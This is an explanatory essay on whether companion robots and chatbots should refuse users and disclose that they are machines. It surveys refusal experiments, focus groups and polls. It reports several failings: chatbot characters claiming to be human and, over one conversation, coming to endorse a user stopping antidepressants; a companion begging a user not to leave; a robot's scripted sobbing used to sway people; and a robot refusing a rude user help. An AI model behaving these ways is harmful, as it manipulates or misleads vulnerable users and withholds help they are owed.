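# Should companion robots be able to refuse users, and should they have to say they are machines?

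## What companion robots are, and the two questions about their design

A companion robot is a physical machine that keeps a person company, or helps care for them, through social behaviour such as talking or responding to touch. A companion chatbot is software that maintains an ongoing, personal, human-like relationship with its user. Designers of either kind have to decide whether it may refuse a user's requests and whether it must tell the user that it is a machine. Roboticists and philosophers took up both questions when companion robots were rare and found mostly in laboratories and nursing homes. Companies and legislatures now have to answer them for products that people use every day.

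### The kinds of companion

Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, define a social robot as one whose purpose is to interact with people in interpersonal ways. It need not look human. Paro, the best-known robot pet, looks like a baby seal and reacts when someone strokes it. Care robots work with old, ill or disabled people, and may fetch things, give reminders or chat. Sex robots are life-size figures, usually female, which some makers also present as romantic partners. Nyholm et al. judged the models of 2023 fairly rudimentary. AI toys are soft toys or small figures that use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to talk with young children.

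Most users, though, have a chatbot. Replika offers each user a lasting friend or partner. On Character.AI, people chat with characters that they or other users have created, from celebrities to therapists. The company reports more than 20 million users a month, according to *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026). *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes some people who make their own companion by giving a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude a persona and a memory, then maintain the relationship themselves. This practice complicates any legal definition of a companion.

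How many people use chatbots for companionship depends heavily on what counts as companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes. These include romantic chat, company when lonely, advice on personal matters and amusement, so the figure covers more than companionship in the ordinary sense. However, 31% of that group consider their chatbot a friend, which is about one adult internet user in twelve. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that a similar share of American adults, 8%, call themselves frequent users of companion apps.

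People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are a poor guide to the relationship they form with it. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

The debate about robots has spread to chatbots because its main arguments don't depend on the machine having a body. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of an AI companion that covers "either a robot or a virtual conversational agent" that can maintain a long-term relationship. Speech alone is enough to trigger anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human thoughts or feelings in something that may have none. Hwang and colleagues stress that people can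 form bonds with AI companions while fully aware that they aren't human. A body still matters for refusal, because a robot that refuses may leave a physical task undone, whereas a chatbot mostly withholds words.

### For whose sake a companion might refuse

People don't object when a robot declines a task because it cannot do it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) observe in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that people are uneasy about refusals on other grounds, and these are easiest to sort by who benefits.

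When a robot obeys a thoughtless order, the person harmed is often someone other than the user. Briggs and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (Scheutz, 2016) gives the example of a preschooler who orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window, which may put a passer-by at risk.

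A refusal can also protect the user. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, discuss a robot guide dog that will not cross the road because a driver is running a red light, and a household robot that will not bring beer to an alcoholic. In their scheme, a user may override a refusal that protects only himself, but not one that protects bystanders, who have had no chance to consent to the risk. The guide dog does not fit this scheme well, because they would give its owner no override even though much of the danger is to him. Perhaps the difference is that a blind owner cannot see the car and so has not accepted the risk, while the drinker knows the effects of beer. If so, whether a user may override a refusal depends on what he knows as well as on who could be hurt.

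Refusals for the sake of the machine are harder to define. A robot taxi that will not drive off-road because the ground would wreck it is, in practice, protecting its owner's property. A machine would need interests of its own to refuse for its own sake in a stricter sense. The literature review *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021) found that some writers argue for moral consideration out of concern for the machines themselves, and others because of the effect on human moral character.

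That concern for the user's character, and for social norms, is a separate reason for a robot to refuse. A companion that puts up with cruelty might teach its user, or a child watching, that cruelty is acceptable. Briggs and colleagues cite early experiments in which a robot responded to an improper order by asking for clarification, and even that seemed to have a bad influence on the people who heard it.

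Finally, a refusal may serve the operator, the company that offers the companion and sets how it behaves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that companies routinely add their own instructions to the user's, and that secret ones may conflict with what the user wants. A companion could refuse a request because of such an instruction and give the user a kinder reason. A companion can also resist when a user tries to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a woman recalls that her companion spoke of suicide and begged her to stay when she tried to end the relationship. It is hard to see how this helped her. But the companion was playing a character from a book who had a mental illness, so role-play may explain its behavior just as well as a design meant to keep customers.

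Refusals also differ in form. A companion can refuse and not give in, with or without offering an alternative. In a test scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot refuses to lift an overloaded crate but offers to fetch a dolly. A companion can also protest but comply when the user insists, which leaves the final decision to the human. Or it can withdraw by ending the conversation or ceasing to respond, so the user loses its company as well as what they asked for.

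### What a companion might disclose

The simplest disclosure is that the companion is a machine. Even this can't be taken for granted, since Hengesbach and Winters report that Character.AI's chatbots may say they are human when asked.

A companion might also disclose that it does not feel what it displays. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "superficial state deception" for signalling an inner state that the machine lacks, such as affection. Telling users that the companion is a machine does not solve this problem. In the Elon University survey, 36% of the users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, even though they had just told the pollster that they were using AI. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that AI systems should elicit emotional responses that fit the systems' real capacities and moral standing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)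 notes that this policy assumes somebody can assess that standing with reasonable confidence. If nobody can, an honest companion would say that nobody knows whether it feels anything.

It also matters whose interests the companion serves. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational systems should have to disclose conflicts of interest, as doctors and lawyers must. A chatbot that advises on small-business loans would have to reveal if payday lenders fund its operator. With a companion, the conflict is more likely to be over the user's time and attachment, because the operator may profit when the user stays longer. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) distinguishes a developer's duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests its judgment serves, from its duty of candour, which concerns what the user is told. A company could therefore be entirely candid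 about a companion that it had designed to serve the company's own interests.

### A lonely man and his medicine

Suppose a man who lives alone has talked with a companion every evening for months. One night he asks it whether it is a real person. Then he says his medicine makes him feel flat, and asks the companion to agree that he should stop taking it.

A truthful answer about status is no, it is a machine. But he may have been asking whether anyone is there who cares about him, and only a disclosure about feeling would address that. He would learn from a disclosure about interests that the company may earn more if he comes back tomorrow, which he might like to know before he treats the companion's agreement as a friend's.

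When he brings up the medicine, the obvious reason to refuse is his own health. Other people's interests also matter if he has children to look after, or if his illness makes him a danger to someone. The machine has nothing at stake. A refusal might uphold the norm that such decisions belong with a doctor, or keep him from getting used to company that never disagrees; 35% of the users in the Elon University survey said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. The operator also wants to avoid a lawsuit, and a refusal written to protect the operator could use exactly the same words as one written to protect him. Because he is asking only for agreement, he can still stop his medicine whatever the companion answers, whereas a robot that keeps the beer in the fridge gets in its owner's way.

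How the companion refuses matters here. If it withdraws, he faces the decision alone. If it protests and then gives in, he gets the endorsement he wanted and may trust it more because the companion was reluctant.

Hengesbach and Winters found something close to that. A researcher posed as an adult unhappy with their antidepressants and psychiatrist, and held one long conversation with each of five popular therapist or psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. Two of the characters urged caution at first but ended up supporting the plan to stop the medicine. One initially asked whether the user had spoken to the doctor. Fifteen messages later it was praising the user's bravery, and it eventually encouraged the user to disregard the doctor. With only one conversation per character, the test shows that a refusal can weaken in this way, but not how often it does. In an account in the AI Incident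 Database, the tester mentions that Character.AI has added warning labels. A label may tell the man what he is talking to, but it does not make the chatbot keep urging caution about the medicine.

### How refusal and disclosure affect each other

Refusing requests can make a machine seem to have a will of its own. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) lists refusing and upholding boundaries among the cues that make AI seem self-determining, and users in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) saw more agency in companions that voiced differing opinions. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) looked at this most closely in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, in which 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day. Day occasionally refused requests, perhaps because of safety training by the company that supplied the underlying model. Participants generally took the refusals as Day setting its own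 boundaries, and one felt a need to make amends for hurting its feelings. A refusal meant to protect a user could therefore strengthen the belief that disclosure is supposed to correct.

A refusal can also remind a user that the system is a machine. Another participant asked Day for detailed role-play and was declined, but liked the limit because "it reminds you it's an AI with rules". *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who seek companionship, counts both restating that the system is artificial and turning down an emotional role as "boundary-maintaining" replies.

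Disclosure can undercut a refusal. Once the man with the medicine has heard that his companion is a program with no known feeling for him, he can ask why he should listen to it about his health. A companion that let him go on believing in its affection might hold him back more effectively, but it would do so by deceiving him. It is uncertain how much disclosure weakens a refusal. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions, and those who had set up the timers and instructions themselves still experienced the companion as making its own choices. Yun and colleagues' participants still spoke of what Day "wanted" after they had seen its programmed goals. So people can know fully how a companion works and still have the impression that it has a will, at least among those willing to spend weeks with one. Neither study measured whether they also give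 its advice as much weight as before.

### The basic case on each side

The case for letting companion robots refuse is that users forget things, lose their tempers and sometimes mean harm, and a robot that obeys every instruction will carry out the mistaken and harmful ones too. A robot that can only agree is also not much use to someone who needs to hear that he is wrong. The case against is that people have machines to get things done as they wish, and adults are entitled to take risks that others think foolish. The robot may also have misread the situation. And because the company that builds the robot sets its limits, a refusal imposes that company's judgment on users in their own homes.

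In favor of disclosure, Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that emotional attachment leads people to trust what chatbots tell them too much, and that the products should stop pretending to be human. A user who does not know what he is talking to can hardly judge its advice. Two researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argue against regular reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say such reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. In The Independent, Laestadius says that current evidence does not show that reminders prevent attachment, and Campos-Castillo adds that many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. Four of the 22 participants in Yun and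 colleagues' study described something similar. The two researchers accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they call for studies of the best wording. They object to reminders that arrive on a schedule, whether or not the user has asked, which is different from answering a user who has just asked whether he is talking to a machine.

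## A robot that protests: experiments on refusing commands

A robot allowed to refuse orders needs a way to tell which ones to refuse. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions an order should meet before a robot accepts it, and describe a program that applies them. Their laboratory at Tufts University also ran experiments on how people react when a robot objects.

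### Five conditions for accepting a command

Scheutz gives the example of a distracted owner who tells a household robot to run the garbage disposal while spoons and knives are stuck in it. The robot would have to check five things:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this? It needs a stored procedure for running the disposal, and without one it should answer that it doesn't know how.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it, both normally and at this moment? A robot with a broken arm may not be able to work the switch.
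3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now? If it is halfway through helping someone out of a chair, the disposal has to wait.
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to obey this speaker? The owner's order counts, but a visitor's may not.
5. Normative permissibility: would the action violate a norm? This is where the cutlery matters.

The 2015 program counted an action as unsafe only if it might harm an agent, so it would not have refused a command just because the garbage disposal would ruin the cutlery. For it to refuse on safety grounds, someone would have had to write a rule that metal in a running disposal can injure a person, and the robot would have had to detect the metal. Briggs and colleagues later included unnecessary property damage among the outcomes that can justify a refusal.

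The program also doesn't go through the conditions in the order of the list. It looks for a procedure first. Then it works out whether to adopt the goal at all, which covers role and permissibility together. Only after that does it try to act and find out whether something prevents it. The rule for adopting a goal is:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

In words, robot α adopts the goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. The obligation depends on who is speaking. A supervisor can order most things, and an administrator can also order a reserved set. The permission comes from a single principle, that any agent may decline to do what is unsafe.

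Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated refusal with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it answered, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the order, it said this was unsafe. The two refusals came from different parts of the program. The robot accepted the first order as a goal and failed when its sonar found no floor. By the second order it had stored that fact, so the safety principle blocked the goal before the robot tried anything. The person then promised to catch it and repeated the order, and the robot walked.

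This is sensible behaviour if the promise is true, because the person has supplied a fact that the robot lacked. But the program could not check whether the person could or would catch the robot. Scheutz himself describes a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks, so the robot's ball flies out of an open window. The safety of a companion robot that accepts its user's word in this way depends on the user's honesty.

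The role condition can also go wrong. Briggs and colleagues imagine a care home resident who asks a robot to follow her because she needs help in her room. They treat going with her as a mistake, since the robot was supposed to stay available in the common area. That seems right if she wants a cushion moved, but wrong if she has found her husband on the floor. To apply the condition properly, the robot would first have to find out what she needs help with.

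### The tower experiment

For the study in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz told Tufts students that they would command a Nao robot in ordinary speech to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one red, one blue and one yellow. The students had to topple only one to complete the task, but were told that more was better. While each student waited in the room, the robot placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and said that it had built the tower itself and was very proud of it. It later asked the student to be careful around its tower.

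In the first experiment, with 20 students, the robot obeyed every order from ten of them but resisted when any of the other ten told it to knock down the red tower. At the first order, it said it had just built the tower. At the second, it said it had worked really hard on it. At the third, it cried "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over.

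All ten students with an obedient robot had it topple the red tower. Four of the ten whose robot protested left the tower standing. If the protest had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time (the paper prints the probability as .4334, but the counts give .0433). After the robot objected, eight of the ten sent it to a different tower, though some later returned to the red one. The other two had no other tower left. Students who faced the protest were also much less comfortable giving the order, rating their comfort at 5.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 8.5 for those with an obedient robot.

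A second experiment tested the protest on 13 more students, and eight left the tower standing. One of those eight never ordered the robot to topple it, so that student never heard the protest.

In *When Robots Object*, a robot's written protest worked at least as well as a spoken one. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz compared the two because speech makes a machine seem human, so the robot's voice might have been what moved people. In the written version, the same words appeared on a laptop screen and a typed crying face replaced the sobs, but the robot still knelt.

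| Group | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient robot | 10 | 0 |
| Spoken protest, first experiment | 10 | 4 |
| Spoken protest, second experiment | 13 | 8 |
| Spoken protest, comparison with text | 21 | 8 |
| Written protest | 21 | 11 |

The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but its own counts differ in the opposite direction.

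In their 2021 review, Briggs and colleagues report that roughly a third to a half of participants stopped before the refusals ran out. The effect also appeared when a different robot had built the tower, and when the robot did not look human. They add that a hidden person controlled the robots, which did no moral reasoning of their own. The experiments therefore tested how people react to a refusal, not whether a robot can decide when a refusal is warranted.

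They also tested those reactions under easy conditions, since the participants were students who had nothing personal at stake and could stop after knocking down one tower without failing the task. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz point out that much of this research, including the work on robots that object to commands, covers short meetings between one person and one robot, and that the effects of living with robots are unknown. Someone who lived with the tower robot, for example, would soon learn that it always obeys the fourth order.

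### How harsh a refusal should sound

The tower robot pleaded, but a robot can also question an order or tell the person off. Which response is appropriate depends partly on what the person asked for.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, studied robot refusals using the concept of "face" from politeness theory. Face is the public image a person wants to keep up, including the wish to have others approve of them and what they want, and the wish to act without interference. A face threat is anything said or done that damages either. A moral refusal threatens both because it expresses disapproval of the request and obstructs it. Jackson and colleagues predicted that people would think a refusal appropriate when its face threat matched the seriousness of the request.

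Fifty-eight American adults watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, teaching two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give her a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper responds to each request either gently, by asking whether the student is sure she should be asking for that, or harshly, with a rebuke such as: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations.

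The rebuke was far too harsh for the request for a hint. The ratings were about 89,000 times more likely if its harshness really differed from the ideal than if it didn't, a ratio called the Bayes factor, which the study used to measure evidence. Rebuking this request was also the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable. The gentle question seemed too mild for the wallet request, but the evidence for this was weak (a Bayes factor under 3), and Pepper's likeability did not drop noticeably. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the gentle side.

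Another of their results supports that advice. They had expected the rebuke to make people judge compliance with the request more severely, but it made no meaningful difference. The rebuke therefore lost the robot some goodwill compared with the hint, without any measurable benefit.

However, the participants were only watching, so the study measures how a refusal looks to a bystander. A companion robot will often refuse its own user with nobody else in the room, and people may take a rebuke much harder when it is meant for them.

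### Asking for clarification can look like consent

A gentle question can also give the wrong impression if it is about how to carry out the order. Robots that understand speech commonly ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the order is acceptable. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch Sean. If the robot asks which Sean, it appears willing to punch one of them, even if it would refuse once it knew which one the person meant.

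They tested this on another 58 people. Half watched a video in which a man ordered Pepper to knock over a computer in a laboratory, and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Before the videos, nearly everyone thought that knocking one over would be wrong. Afterwards, the first group found it more acceptable than before, and their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the second group's. The first group also thought that Pepper would find it more acceptable.

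Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's order alone might have caused this shift, because the two groups heard different orders. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) largely removes that doubt by keeping the order the same. In this later study, 80 people watched a man alone in an office tell Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says in stilted wording that it will not steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who heard the question thought the theft more permissible than people who heard the refusal. Participants also found the refusal more appropriate and the robot that gave it more intelligent. Pepper did not stay silent in any version, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question may have weakened it.

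The refusal came from a program that simulates every reading of an ambiguous order before the robot speaks. If only one reading is both permissible and possible, the robot says it is assuming that one and acts on it. If several are, it asks which of those the person means. If none is, it explains why it can't comply instead of asking the person to choose among them.

These results also count against the tower robot's behavior. If a robot can seem willing to do something wrong merely by asking a question, one that objects three times and then obeys probably seems even more willing. A child watching might learn that it is fine to insist. Jackson and colleagues say that displays of distress and protests like those in the tower experiment are not enough where a robot must never comply. Protest followed by obedience suits cases where the decision belongs to the user.

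### A robot that moves away

A robot can also refuse without words, by leaving. In a Japanese shopping mall, children blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. Brščić and colleagues (2015) built a statistical model of when such abuse was likely and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. This made abuse in the mall less frequent.

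This robot protected itself by staying away from the children, which did not depend on what they believed about its feelings. That suits a public robot, which can go and serve other people. A companion robot at home has nobody else to serve, and its user may depend on its company or help. Its leaving the room would be a far greater loss to that user than it was to the children in the mall.

### Whether robots should protest because people yield

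The tower experiments seem to suggest that robots should protest, and Briggs and Scheutz offer a good reason for it. Designers may let users override a robot's refusal, and a protest could keep people from doing so thoughtlessly.

But the students yielded over a stack of cans. Nobody would have been hurt if it fell, and the robot had no good reason to save it. If a protest works for a cause this trivial, it may well work for a bad one. The companion chatbot that begged a woman not to end their relationship was using much the same technique. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot acts for the person in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community, and the user cannot tell which from the robot's sobbing.

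The robot's distress was also faked, which makes it an example of what Danaher calls superficial state deception. Faked feeling may be harmless in a robot seal that someone strokes for comfort, but here it was used to change people's decisions. One participant noticed this and wrote that they were "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than they had expected.

Briggs and Scheutz have a partial defence. If a robot is autonomous, they suggest, its distress could be a meaningful sign of a bad state in the system, even if nothing is suffering. This would apply to a robot that whimpered when its motor overheated, but not to the tower robot, whose displays followed a script that an experimenter ran from another room. Briggs and Scheutz say that people could consider such displays "meaningless trickery" if they believe that the robot is remote-controlled. In the second experiment,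 the students who forced the robot to topple the tower were more confident than those who relented that it was remote-controlled, as it in fact was (7.6 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale). Since the students gave these ratings afterwards, some may have settled on that belief to excuse what they had done. Still, the result suggests that the protest worked best on people who didn't realise the robot was remote-controlled.

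Some evidence suggests that the crying was unnecessary. In the first experiment, students who toppled the tower and students who spared it reported similar discomfort. In the comparison of speech with text, participants spared the tower just as readily after a written protest as after a spoken one. Of the six who chose to explain why after a spoken protest, four mentioned the robot's emotional display. Of the eleven who did so after a written protest, ten mentioned only its reluctance. A designer might infer that a robot can protest without crying and still be heeded.

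That goes a little too far, because even the written protest came from a robot that had boasted of its work and pleaded for it. Neither version gave a plain, true reason, such as that the experimenters needed the tower for the next student. Testing such a reason against the protest would be easy, and it is the comparison that matters most for design. If people yielded as often to the plain reason, the sobbing would be unnecessary. If they yielded much less often, that would mean most of the protest's effect came from the pretence. The Nao at the edge had already given an honest objection when it reported that there was no support ahead.

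### Robots run on language models

In all these experiments, the robots spoke lines written by people or sentences that a program assembled from explicit rules. Many newer robots use a language model to interpret orders and compose replies. In 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading example of such a model, Briggs and colleagues advised against relying on neural text generation alone in any robot that deals with people. They argued that these models produce text without regard to whether it is accurate or moral, and that people are very sensitive to how a refusal is phrased. They also thought it critical that a robot represent its principles explicitly, because otherwise it can't cite them in its defence.

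For *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and other researchers gave several language models instructions that a robot might receive. The models accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid. Those models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of how often a current model would agree. But they show that a model can converse fluently and still fail to refuse when it should.

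The older robots' refusals were easy to trace, but they covered only the hazards that someone had thought to write down. Scheutz admitted in 2016 that his laboratory's programs were a long way from handling his own household examples, because a robot needs so much background knowledge to recognize that a ball might fly through a window and into traffic. A language model has much of that knowledge and would not need a rule about spoons in a garbage disposal. But the explanation it gives for a refusal may not be the real cause, and it can produce an emotional plea as easily as a safety warning.

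The two approaches could be combined. A robot could use a language model to interpret an order and predict its possible consequences, then use explicit rules like those of 2015 to decide whether to obey. If it refused, it could name the rule behind the refusal, and its owner could look up the rule and see who had added it.

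## A care robot that will not help a rude user

Unlike the robots in those experiments, a care robot may work in a house where no one else can fetch its user a drink. Researchers have imagined a care robot that tries to improve a rude user's manners by refusing to help.

### Nina and her Care-O-bot

ACCOMPANY was a European research project that developed new uses for the Care-O-bot, a wheeled service robot with an arm. It aimed to help older people who were physically frail but mentally sound to keep living at home. *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) describes a user called Nina, who is 70 and had a stroke two years ago. She can use her arm again, but one side of her face droops, which embarrasses her. She has been irritable since the stroke. Her daughter has come to dread visiting because Nina shouts at her, and two cleaners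 have refused to keep working for her. She is usually polite to her friends.

Nina's robot is programmed to refuse any request she makes in a sharp or demanding tone. It encourages her to say please and thank you, and will not help until she does. Nina is furious and insists that someone reprogram it to do what she asks, however she asks.

Draper and Sorell invented this story for focus groups to discuss, but the idea came from a real prototype. Roboticists in Siena had given the Care-O-bot a tablet that the user could squeeze to summon it urgently, and a face on the screen that looked annoyed if she squeezed it for every request. They hoped this would keep isolated people in touch with ordinary norms of patience and politeness.

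### What the focus groups said

The project held 21 focus groups: nine in France, six in the Netherlands and six in the UK. The participants were 55 older people, 30 relatives or friends who looked after someone, and 38 professional carers, with separate groups for each. Draper labelled passages in the English transcripts by the value or theme they expressed, and Sorell checked her labels. The project could afford to translate only some of the French and Dutch transcripts, so local researchers labelled the rest after everyone had agreed on an interpretation. Draper and Sorell concede that this made the data less reliable.

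Many participants thought the stroke might have caused Nina's rudeness, either directly or through pain and frustration. In that case, they said, people should tolerate it and the robot should do as she asks. But a Dutch professional carer pointed out that Nina is polite to her friends, so she can evidently control herself.

Those who took this second view disagreed about the robot. Some approved of its program because a more pleasant Nina would keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter. Others thought rudeness was wrong even towards a machine. A British participant disagreed, saying that a cleaner has a right to respect at work but a robot does not. A few saw the robot as a useful outlet for Nina, who could shout at it without hurting anyone.

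Some of the strongest objections were to a machine correcting an adult. Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, quote a British participant who called it "infantilising" to have to say please for a cup of tea. The older Dutch participants were more willing to let the robot insist on manners, but there were only ten of them, in two groups, far too few to reveal a national difference.

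The study cannot show what share of people sided with Nina, because people in a focus group respond to one another and not everyone answers every question. Someone who stays silent may agree with the last speaker or may have had no chance to speak. The same person may also argue first that Nina can't help it and then that she can. Even a show of hands would mostly have reflected the views of the project's own volunteer panels, since many of the participants came from them. The study does show which reasons people find relevant, including one that matters a great deal for design.

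### Rude or urgent

Several participants feared that the robot could not tell a rude request from an urgent one. Someone who has fallen or is choking may not ask politely. A program that detects rudeness from a sharp tone will also flag people who are frightened or in pain, and a stroke can change how a person's voice sounds.

A robot with a current language model would do better than the Care-O-bot of 2014, because it could consider what Nina said as well as how she said it. It would still make mistakes. Mistaking urgency for rudeness is more serious than the reverse, because Nina may lie on the floor until someone visits, rather than just get her tea without saying please. The robot ought therefore to help whenever it is in doubt, and could insist on manners only for plainly trivial requests.

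### Rehabilitation as a reason to refuse

Draper and Sorell nevertheless defend some refusals. They point out that participants did not wholeheartedly condemn the cleaners for leaving, and ask why a robot should not do something similar. One possible answer is that a robot has no feelings to hurt. Another is that a robot is a kind of servant, and setting conditions is outside a servant's role.

Draper and Sorell reject the second answer. They argue that a care robot is there to restore or preserve its user's independence, with her general consent, so it should follow the norms of rehabilitation rather than her wishes of the moment. A physiotherapist has to tell real need from reluctance, and sometimes makes a patient do things that hurt. This is justified because the patient benefits overall, the therapist keeps the harm as small as possible, and the patient has agreed to both the aim and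 the method. Draper and Sorell say that if these conditions justify a human in causing discomfort, they also justify a machine that works under the same safeguards. They add that illness excuses people from some ordinary duties, such as working or being polite, but that in return patients should cooperate with their recovery.

This argument works better for another of the project's invented users, Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal faster if she moves about. She has the robot bring her water, although her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. If the robot refused to go alone, Marie would have to take the walk she needs to get her drink. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports that some participants in the same focus groups feared she would go without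 water instead. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in, but warn that a robot that does everything for its user can erode the abilities she still has.

It is much less clear what the treatment is in Nina's case. She already knows how to be polite, as her friends could confirm, and her outbursts at her daughter are partly about her own condition. Having to say please to a robot seems unlikely to make her less angry about her face. It might make her angrier, since professional carers in the focus groups expected older people to resent being forced to change. Draper and Sorell themselves call enforcing manners more controversial than physiotherapy, and suggest that standing up to Nina may be a job for her daughter and the cleaners.

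### Consent, and a robot that cannot be hurt

The argument also depends on Nina's consent. Draper and Sorell assume that she accepted the robot knowing what it would do, and many of the older participants assumed much the same about the robots in the other scenarios. One said that if you have chosen to have the thing in your house, you must accept what it does.

But Nina now wants it changed, and a patient who agrees to a treatment may later stop it. Draper and colleagues likewise say that nobody should compel a user to work with the robot, though the provider may take it away if she won't. They compare this to accepting a car on condition that you give the neighbours lifts. That seems fair if she can manage without the robot, but less fair if losing it would mean moving into a care home. One British participant approved of holding Marie to her agreement only on the assumption that nobody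 had made her choose between the robot and a care home. The agreement may also be less informed than it looks. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) cites the worry that whoever explains the robot to the user can decide what to leave out.

Draper and Sorell defend refusal even though they had put respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life, first among the values in their framework for care robots. They reconcile the two by treating the refusal as part of a plan the user has chosen. A robot that refused without such a plan would be acting paternalistically, overriding someone's choice for her own good.

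Draper and Sorell observe that if Nina can't control her temper, her rudeness is not a choice, so respect for her choices is no reason to put up with it. That is correct, but it doesn't help the case for refusing, because the robot would merely be withholding help from a sick woman who cannot do what it demands.

Rudeness cannot hurt a robot, which also weakens the comparison with the cleaners. They left at least partly to protect themselves, and Draper and Sorell agree that there are limits to what people should endure, even from someone who is not responsible for her actions. A robot has nothing of its own to protect, so it can refuse only for the sake of Nina or the people around her. Her daughter has the best claim to protection, because she cannot resign as the cleaners did. But the robot is punishing Nina for how she speaks to it, not to her daughter. A human carer who withheld a cup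 of tea would also probably relent within the hour, but a robot never tires and could refuse all day.

### The alcohol poll and the question of ownership

Nina calls the robot hers, but the story leaves open who bought it and who wrote the rule about manners. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink* (2015) reports an online poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, on whether that matters. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In another, Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke, wants junk food.

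The poll drew 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said that the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey the patient if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly.

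The percentages describe only these respondents, who chose to take part. Readers of a robotics site are unlikely to resemble the public, let alone frail people who depend on a carer. The shift between the two versions is somewhat better evidence, because the same people answered both. It shows that ownership mattered to many of them, although seeing the two versions together may have suggested that it should. The phrase "at least some of the time" also covers both people who would allow Emma one glass of wine and people who would never refuse her. A poll also cannot show that an owner is entitled to decide what a patient drinks.

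If a hospital lends Emma a wheelchair, few people would accept one that refused to enter a pub, even though the hospital owns it. But a nurse from the same hospital could decline to pour her a drink. So whether the robot may refuse seems to depend on whether it is more like the wheelchair or the nurse, rather than on who owns it. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, found that focus group participants switched between such views of the robot, depending on which best supported their intuition about the case.

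Emma's frailty matters more than who owns the robot. A fitter woman with the same illness could ignore the robot and walk to the shop, but for Emma a refusal amounts to a ban. It could also be dangerous, because a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become seriously ill. However, Jenkins and Draper point out that if drinking damages an older person's health, her carers may have more work later. That gives carers a legitimate interest in how much she drinks, but hardly a right to control it completely.

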